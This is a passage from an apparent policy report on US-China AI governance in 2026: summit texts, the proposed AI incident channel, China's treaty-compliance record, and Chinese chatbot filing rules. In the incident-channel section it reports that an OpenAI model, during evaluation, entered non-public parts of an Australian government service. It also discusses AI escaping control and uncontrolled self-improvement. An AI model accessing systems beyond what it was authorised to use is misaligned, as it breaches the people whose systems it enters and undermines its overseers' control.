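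Gao allowed one exception, saying restrictions could apply to systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. That is close to the 2024 red line on self-improvement. Faisal reports that the panellists agreed the industry was already dealing with AI that helps build its successors. Xue, who chaired the discussion, warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would break through the limits they had set. Chinese advisers might therefore find it easier to support a rule against uncontrolled self-improvement than a general slowdown. Agreeing on what counts as uncontrolled would be difficult, since American and Chinese developers both use AI in their own research.

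### Why Beijing distrusts American proposals

In his September essay, Amodei proposed combining a slowdown with chip controls on China and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. This confirmed what many in China already suspected about American safety proposals. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

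China's strongest argument against a pause is that it would preserve an American advantage in models and chips that China might otherwise overcome. If the leading country also decides when AI has become dangerous, it can call for a halt whenever a rival gets too close. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" (The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026).

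Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) also see little difference between the two sides of the American debate, arguing that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China. They had some evidence for this. The same week, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China, while Amodei's plan for a slowdown aimed to keep that edge.

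Chip controls make the suspicion worse, because from Beijing's point of view an agreement would require China to open its data centres to a country that is trying to keep advanced chips out of them. In July Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and Chen's fourth risk was largely a complaint about export controls and the Entity List. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, speaking to the Associated Press, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States wants China's help while restricting its access to frontier compute.

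The timing of the controls has caused further resentment. On 29 September 2025, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. Beijing said this undermined the talks. Washington suspended the rule that November, after China threatened wide-ranging controls on its exports of rare earths. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that pressure works better than goodwill.

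Chinese leaders also have grounds to doubt that an American promise would outlast an election. The United States joined the nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018. It has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Even Senate approval offers limited protection. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences, and in 2019 it withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, though it cited Russian cheating as the reason for the second withdrawal. A Chinese leader expects to remain in power through several American presidencies, and would have to weigh a permanent concession against a promise that might last four years.

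These objections are strong against a plan that slows everyone down while widening the American lead, but weaker against equal limits combined with some relief from export controls. Whether China would gain from equal limits depends on whether it is closing the gap with the United States, which remains unclear. A pause would take away China's chance to draw level if it is catching up, but would keep it from falling further behind if American companies are pulling away.

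Distrust also does not fully explain why China has not proposed limits of its own. It could have offered a pause on equal terms and left Washington to refuse. State media already accept part of the reasoning for a pause, since *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) argues that the winner of a race could not escape AI's risks. The simplest explanation is that Chinese leaders do not think the danger is close enough to justify limits.

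James Andrew Lewis, an American who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because the two countries see the risks differently (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). At the same event, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution stressed that even modest official talks are valuable, because a "green light from the top" allows Chinese institutions to engage.

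### China and nuclear weapons

China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for years as a superpower monopoly before joining in 1992. The terms suited it well, because it had first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, and the treaty lets the five countries that tested before 1967 keep their weapons and forbids everyone else to acquire them.

China's early compliance with its nuclear nonproliferation commitments was poor. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. After the United States discovered the sale and threatened sanctions, China promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked international safeguards. It later tightened its export laws, accepted additional IAEA reporting rules in 2002, and joined the group of countries that coordinate nuclear exports in 2004. But it then built reactors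 in Pakistan that the United States considered a breach of that group's rules, and China replied that an older contract covered them.

This case shows that China can move from hostility to broad compliance when it has a privileged place in the system and wants the trade that comes with it. It also shows that American intelligence and pressure caused much of that change. It is little evidence of whether China would limit its most important weapons, because the treaty never required China to cut its arsenal by any fixed amount.

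China has consistently refused limits on its nuclear weapons while its arsenal is smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 China had at least 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one. When the first Trump administration asked China to join talks with the United States and Russia in 2020, Fu Cong, then China's chief arms control official, said China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. Beijing called the idea of three-way talks unreasonable and unrealistic when Trump raised it again in 2025. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and Trump still wanted to discuss nuclear weapons with Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that November, as Stan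 reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026).

How far this applies to AI depends on whether Beijing is thinking about the gap in models or in compute. China's models are only months behind, so it might accept equal limits, but it is further behind in compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. That five-to-one ratio is close to the six-to-one ratio in warheads. Chinese negotiators who think in terms of compute would probably want to catch up first or demand that American companies give up chips. They would find it easier to accept a ceiling on each training run than a ceiling on total chips proportional to what each country already has.

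China has also used arms control talks as a bargaining tool. It held a round with the United States in November 2023, the first in almost five years, and suspended the talks the following July to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI inspection system that stopped whenever relations worsened would be of little use, since governments would need it most then.

### The promise on commercial hacking

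In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The security firm FireEye recorded a large fall in break-ins by suspected Chinese groups, although the fall had begun about a year before the agreement. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed, which China denied.

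The promise did not provide for inspections or an agreed way to decide who was behind an attack. American officials could accuse China but could not prove the charge to anyone who distrusted them. Relations between the two countries had also worsened by 2018, which left Beijing with less to lose by breaking it. Of China's past commitments, this one most resembles a joint statement that both sides will avoid dangerous AI. Such a statement might therefore change behaviour for a while, but it would probably do little to restrain secret work that either government badly wanted to do.

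### The Montreal Protocol and CFC-11

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries had to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Manufacturers had used the gas to make insulating foam, and an international fund paid Chinese companies to switch to other chemicals. China reported that it had stopped production.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using the chemical. A year later, scientists used air measurements from two island monitoring stations, in South Korea and Japan, to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese authorities inspected factories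 and closed illegal producers, and emissions fell.

| Emissions of CFC-11 | Before the rise | At the higher level | In 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern China, tonnes a year | 7,200 (2008–2012) | About 15,000 (2014–2017) | 5,000 |
| World, tonnes a year | About 54,000 (2002–2012) | About 70,000 (2018) | 52,000 |

Some emissions would have continued even with perfect compliance, because old foam and refrigerators leak the gas for decades. Scientists estimate that annual emissions from eastern China fell by 10,000 tonnes, give or take 3,000. Despite that uncertainty, the pattern is clear enough to show that large-scale illegal production took place and that most of it stopped.

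Optimists can point out that China corrected a serious violation within about a year of its exposure, and that others detected it without needing China's permission. The episode also fits the theory that local evasion is a bigger problem than deliberate cheating by Beijing. Officials in Shandong and Hebei had hidden other air pollution in the same years. But the measurements cannot show what the central government knew, and it had little reason to protect the producers, because CFC-11 was a cheap foam ingredient with no military value.

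The precedent is less reassuring for a secret AI project. If the central government ran the project itself, there would be no higher authority to shut it down once it was exposed. Training a model also releases no gas that monitoring stations in other countries could detect, and satellites and power records often miss a site with 1,000 chips.

The speed of detection matters even more. Scientists took about five years to notice the new CFC-11 emissions and another year to locate them. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades. But American and Chinese AI models are only three to eight months apart, so a violation that lasted even one year could change which country was ahead.

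## What have the two governments agreed so far?

By 5 December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also reported an understanding that humans must be involved in major military decisions, but China did not mention it in its account of the meeting. The two governments had not agreed on any limit on training or releasing AI models, and none of the steps below is legally binding.

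| Date | Step | Who agreed, and how | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI | 28 countries and the European Union, in a joint text | More summits, but no common rules |
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Officials met but issued no joint statement | No second round |
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi, in separate but matching accounts | No announced talks on applying it |
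| May 2026 | Promise of a government dialogue on AI | Trump and Xi, announced separately | A first session in September |
| September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Trump and Xi, in separate texts that nearly match | Details still unpublished in mid-November |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Not in China's account of the meeting |

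### Before 2026

In the Bletchley Declaration, China and the United States recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on research and policy but accepted no limits. But China did not sign the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, and the United States refused to sign the statement in Paris in February 2025, which China supported.

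Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. That year each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, but both resolutions were general and non-binding.

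The Lima statement of November 2024 was more specific. Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China included the point in its summary of the meeting. Neither country was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, so they gave up little by making the promise. The statement also gave neither side a way to check that the other was complying.

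### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its skill at cyberattacks. Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about the danger. Cyberattacks were a more familiar threat than superintelligence, and a finance ministry had an obvious reason to worry about them. Washington also had a reason to talk to Beijing, since Chinese developers would probably build similar models within months.

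Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. Bessent described the planned talks as a way to stop non-state groups from getting powerful models. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a government dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo described its purpose more broadly, as promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and gave no date for the talks. Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford University's DigiChina forum, were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

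### The first session, in New York

The dialogue began four months later, as part of trade talks. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty.

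Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed they had covered AI, but China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, then in their eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

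Attaching AI to the trade talks gave the dialogue momentum that the Geneva talks had lacked, because Bessent and He already knew each other, had direct access to their leaders, and met often. But trade negotiators are not experts in AI safety, and a dialogue that depends on them could stop when a tariff dispute gets worse. The tariff truce in force in September was due to expire on 10 November, and the leaders extended it by only two months.

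### Comparing the Washington texts

After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the White House published its list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Each list has only three sentences on AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages together.

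| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
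| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agree to establish one for AI incidents |

The American and Chinese texts match on every important point. The White House says both leaders also agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", which here is only Washington's name for AI in general. The Chinese text calls the technology AI throughout and does not mention any such agreement. The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason to check American reports of what Xi has accepted against China's own account.

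The Chinese text also records that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter in an AI emergency that looked like a military attack, but they had not yet signed it.

Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level talks and crisis arrangements as an effort to make relations less dependent on the two leaders. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was more doubtful in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it hard for them to take strong action together.

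### How the incident channel would work

Neither government had published a procedure by mid-November, but a useful warning would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. A developer or government agency notices that an AI system has escaped control, attacked a computer network, or fallen into criminal hands.
2. It tells its own government, which decides whether the incident is serious enough to report.
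3. A designated office sends the other government a message saying what happened, which computers are at risk, and whether the incident was deliberate.
4. The office that receives the message confirms that it is genuine and alerts whoever can block the attack or disconnect the affected machines.
5. The two offices exchange updates until the danger has passed.

A warning between the two governments could come too late to be useful if the first report is slow. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the reports go to a state office. If Washington learned of an escaped AI system only through that process, its warning might reach Beijing long after Chinese engineers had found the system in their own networks.

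On 10 November, Bessent told a New York audience that the two sides had agreed to a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said publicly what would trigger a warning, who would staff the channel, or how either government should respond. China's public summary did not mention testing or human command.

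The standard Bessent proposed in New York for triggering a warning, a "national security event", leaves a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a similar Chinese service, the United States might not have had to report anything under a rule that depended on damage, but it would have had to warn Beijing at once under a rule that covered any unauthorised entry into a government system.

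A low threshold for warnings would lead to more of them and more embarrassment, but it would also give both offices practice. With a high threshold, officials might first use the channel in the middle of a crisis.

The American proposal came from the Treasury, which does not run the country's cyber defences. In China, the officials who negotiate on trade would have to pass a warning to cybersecurity or military agencies. Each government therefore needs an office that answers warnings day and night and has the authority to alert those agencies without first consulting a minister.

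A government that receives a warning has to decide whether to believe it, because a state could carry out a deliberate cyberattack and call it an AI accident to avoid retaliation. Technical records might show that the warning was honest, but they could also reveal how the system works. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article discussed by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting by sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information.

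### Would anyone pick up?

The hotline between Washington and Moscow shows how a good channel can help prevent a misunderstanding. In June 1967, during a war in the Middle East, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake. The United States sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet leaders could have thought the United States was joining the war.

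Similar links with China have often failed when Washington most wanted to use them:

- **1999.** American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, in what the United States called a mistake. The two countries had agreed on a presidential hotline the year before, but President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week.
- **2001.** An American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on the island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials.
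- **2023.** After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008. China said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy for Biden, said in 2021 that the hotlines had "rung in an empty room" for hours. One explanation is that Chinese officials are not allowed to speak for their government in a crisis until its leaders have agreed on a position. Beijing has also refused contact to show anger.

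This poor record is an imperfect test of the AI channel, because in each case the United States wanted a conversation with a senior official who was angry, unprepared, or both. A warning about an escaped AI system requires less of the other side, since a duty officer can read it and pass it on without negotiating. China also has a reason to read a message that might protect its own networks. It sometimes gives notice itself, as in September 2024, when it told the United States in advance that it would test an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. The Pentagon called the notice a step in the right direction.

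The channel will probably work better for sending warnings than for getting answers. If an accident shut down computers in Chinese hospitals and Washington sent a message accepting responsibility, Beijing would probably read it. If computers failed in American hospitals and Washington asked whether a Chinese AI system was responsible, past experience suggests Washington might wait days for an answer. Regular practice could reduce that risk. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline send test messages every hour, so each side knows the line works and someone is there.

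### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's major achievements (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump said that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

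China's official account, which the state news agency Xinhua published, does not confirm the military point.

| Point | American officials' account | China's account |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | Humans must be involved | Not mentioned |
| Human control of AI in general | Trump spoke only of "guardrails" | AI must always remain under human control |
| Safety risks | Both leaders think guardrails are good | The countries should communicate and coordinate more |
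| Incident channel | Bessent said before the meeting that it was agreed | Not mentioned |
| Form | An agreement between the leaders | Something Xi said the two countries should do |

Xi may well have agreed in conversation that humans should stay involved in military decisions. That would be consistent with his general position, and China has neither confirmed nor denied it. The Chinese government published the promise about nuclear weapons after Lima, which let other governments quote it back to Beijing, but after Shenzhen it published only Xi's broader and vaguer words. Until Beijing confirms the military point, other governments have only Bessent's account to rely on.

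Bessent also described the understanding in different ways. In one version, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in others the rule covers only "major" actions or operations. Taken literally, the first version would prohibit weapons that both navies already have, such as ship guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles. The narrower version is therefore more plausible, but it doesn't define "major". It might cover a cyberattack on a power grid but not a drone attack on a single vehicle.

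"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the leaders used in Lima. An officer who has one minute to approve a hundred targets chosen by a computer is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive was already stricter, requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If the Shenzhen understanding is real, it still has some value because it extends the principle from nuclear weapons to other major operations. But it would not limit the development of frontier AI, and neither government could easily check how the other's commanders make decisions.

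Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day. The three leaders' joint declaration covered nuclear war, fuel supplies, UN reform and the immunity of state officials (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*), but contained no agreement on AI. The leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

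### New chip restrictions

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in data centres outside China. This addressed an important gap in the older controls, because Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them there to train models.

Bessent said the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence was still the H200, a second-tier product, and that they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. He also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Washington, then, sees cooperation on incidents and limits on chip sales as compatible, because both are meant to make the United States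 safer.

Beijing has less reason to see it that way, since the new rules limit the computing power of the same companies whose incidents it is supposed to report. Even so, the meeting went ahead, and Xi met Trump at the airport, an honour he had not given any foreign leader since taking power, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). This suggests that modest talks can survive a dispute over chips. It is much less clear that talks about limiting frontier AI could, because China would be giving up something valuable while the restrictions remained.

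### American opposition to global rules

The US government has also tried to keep the dialogue from expanding. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, wrote that talks with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports both this and an American request that the G20, a group of large economies, not govern AI. At the Washington summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

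By November Trump spoke more favorably of guardrails, but the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting concerned military decisions and set no rules for AI companies. An incident channel fits the American position because it does not restrict what companies build, unlike a compute limit with foreign inspectors.

### The November dialogue and the Miami summit

Both governments promised another exchange in the AI dialogue by the end of November. They had not announced a separate date by 17 November, and there appears to have been no public report of a separate session by 5 December. Officials may have met privately, or they may have counted the Shenzhen summit, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. If they counted the summit, AI had to share an hour-long meeting with trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time for the technical details of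 a warning system.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort in Miami. Their main unfinished business was trade, specifically tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and a truce that would expire on 10 January 2027. In Shenzhen they had agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, which could include AI. But neither government had publicly said it expected an AI agreement from the summit, and the American request that the G20 stay out of AI governance made a wider deal there unlikely. The two leaders could still make progress on their own by naming the offices that will run the incident channel and setting a date for the first test message.

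## What do China's AI rules require?

China regulates the AI services its own public uses, but it has accepted no international limit on AI. Before opening a chatbot to the public, a Chinese company must test it, send the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and wait for a filing number. The tests mostly concern political content and harm to consumers, and hardly touch on weapons or loss of control. A company can train a model of any size without filing it, as long as it does not offer the model to the public in mainland China.

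### Recommendation algorithms and synthetic media

China's first rules specifically for algorithms took effect in March 2022. They apply to companies that use algorithms to choose, rank or generate what people see online, from news feeds and short videos to search results and shops. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a guide by the law firm Han Kun, lists the main duties. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and offer minors a mode that limits content and usage time. They must not use what they know about a customer to charge unreasonable prices. Delivery platforms that assign jobs by algorithm must also protect workers' pay and rest.

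Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also assess the services' security and file their algorithms with the CAC. The phrase refers to services that could spread political ideas or help people organise, and it is broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. A company that breaks the rules usually gets a warning first. If it refuses to fix the problem, or the problem is serious, regulators can stop it from posting new content and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000).

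Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. They cover software that generates or alters text, voices, images, video or virtual characters, and they apply to services that offer it and companies that supply the technology. Services must check users' real identities and label content that could mislead the public. If a user wants to alter someone's face or voice, the service must tell the user to get that person's consent. The rules set no fines of their own and rely on penalties in other laws.

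### The 2023 Interim Measures

The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe them as the country's first binding regulation on generative AI. They apply to anyone who offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio or video. If a foreign service breaks them, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can have it blocked.

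The English translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) sets out what a provider must do:

- uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image
- take steps against discrimination in training data and answers
- use lawfully obtained data and respect copyright and privacy
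- stop illegal content when it appears, retrain the model to correct the fault, and report it to the authorities
- warn or cut off users who break the law with the service, and report them too
- explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request

These measures contain no fines either. Regulators apply penalties from other laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a company's previous year's revenue for grave privacy violations. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

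### Labels and the amended Cybersecurity Law

Since September 2025, AI services have had to put a visible or audible label on most AI-made content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and, depending on what they find, tell viewers that a post is, may be, or is suspected of being AI-made. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months. Penalties again come from other laws.

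One of those laws, the Cybersecurity Law, became tougher when amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. It binds network operators, which in practice includes any online business. A new article on AI gives the state tasks, such as supporting research and monitoring risks, but sets no new duties for companies. More important, regulators can now fine an operator up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), 20 times the old maximum, if it fails to remove prohibited content and the consequences are especially serious.

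### AI companions

The newest rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion service. Providers must also let parents receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use and block particular characters.

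The rules also give adults some protection. A provider may not design a companion to replace users' real relationships or to make users dependent on it. If a user appears to be addicted, the service must issue a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user talks about suicide, the provider must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. When users ask to leave, the provider must let them go without trying to keep them talking.

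Providers must send a safety assessment to the provincial office of the CAC before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that a companion app's provider has done this before listing the app. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can lose the right to offer the service and be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if it has endangered someone's life or health and caused harm.

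The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, support the rules' aims but find the definitions loose. They also object that the rules identify vulnerable people mainly by age. A lonely 30-year-old with severe depression may be in more danger than a healthy pensioner, so they would also consider users' mental state.

### The general AI law

China has not passed a general AI law, so it still regulates AI through separate rules. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 plan referred only to work on legislation for AI's "healthy development". In July 2026 the state planning agency called for faster work on the law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

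A general AI law could cover much more than the current rules. A 2023 draft by scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would have required a licence to develop or provide any AI on a government list of risky products. The requirement would have applied to work inside a company, before any public launch.

A law passed by the legislature could also set larger fines. The legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, but government departments issued the specific rules on algorithms and AI described above. Since 2021 the State Council has generally capped the fines that departments can create at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan for harm to someone's life or health, unless it approves more. The fines in the companion rules are exactly at these limits. The small fines therefore reflect the limited powers of the CAC and its partners, as well as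 any wish to be lenient.

### How a chatbot gets its filing number

When a Chinese company wants to offer a model it has trained as a public chatbot, there is an official standard for its safety assessment. The standard took effect in November 2025, and *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard is formally a recommendation, but according to its introduction, it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting a filing number.

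1. **The company checks its training data.** It takes a sample from each website or dataset before collecting anything, and rejects the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples the data again after collection and filters everything before training. It also needs people's consent to use their personal information.
2. **It prepares the tests.** It compiles at least 10,000 keywords for detecting forbidden content and writes at least 2,000 test questions on 31 listed risks. It writes another 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
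3. **It tests the model.** People and software both check samples of the data and the chatbot's answers against the pass marks below.
4. **It applies to the local CAC office.** It submits an application form, the assessment report, its user agreement, the rules it gave the people who labelled its data, its keyword list and its test questions. Local officials review the documents and can test the chatbot themselves.
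5. **The national CAC decides.** If it accepts the application, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.
6. **Supervision continues after launch.** The company must show the model's name and filing number in its app. The standard tells it to monitor what users type, update the keywords weekly and the test questions monthly, and assess the model again after an important upgrade.

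| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
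| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Because of the last test, a company can't simply block every sensitive subject. The questions a chatbot should answer include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. The developer therefore has to train the model to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than making it refuse to answer.

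A 90 percent pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, and they could all concern the same risk. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains 20 about leaking trade secrets, the minimum for that risk. A random draw of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and a model that got all ten wrong would lose only one percentage point. Officials might notice the weakness, but the model could still pass. The company also writes its own questions, so it could make them easy.

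Officials can correct for this with their own tests. In 2024, employees of Chinese AI companies told the *Financial Times* that CAC staff had come to their offices to question the models. One company failed at first, was not told clearly why, and needed months to pass. The process now seems quicker, at least in Beijing, where the city's authorities reported in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months and were giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

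A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model follows an easier process, registering the app with the local office instead of filing nationally. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 apps had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted more services in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446).

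Very few of these can be frontier models, since Jernite and colleagues counted only twelve Chinese organisations that had trained a model of at least 500 billion parameters. Foreign companies can also file. Apple's AI service completed filing in November for use on tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Filing is formally a type of registration, but for public chatbots it works much like a licence, because companies wait for approval before a full launch. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie chatbot to everyone only on 31 August 2023, after it got permission.

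### How the rules are made

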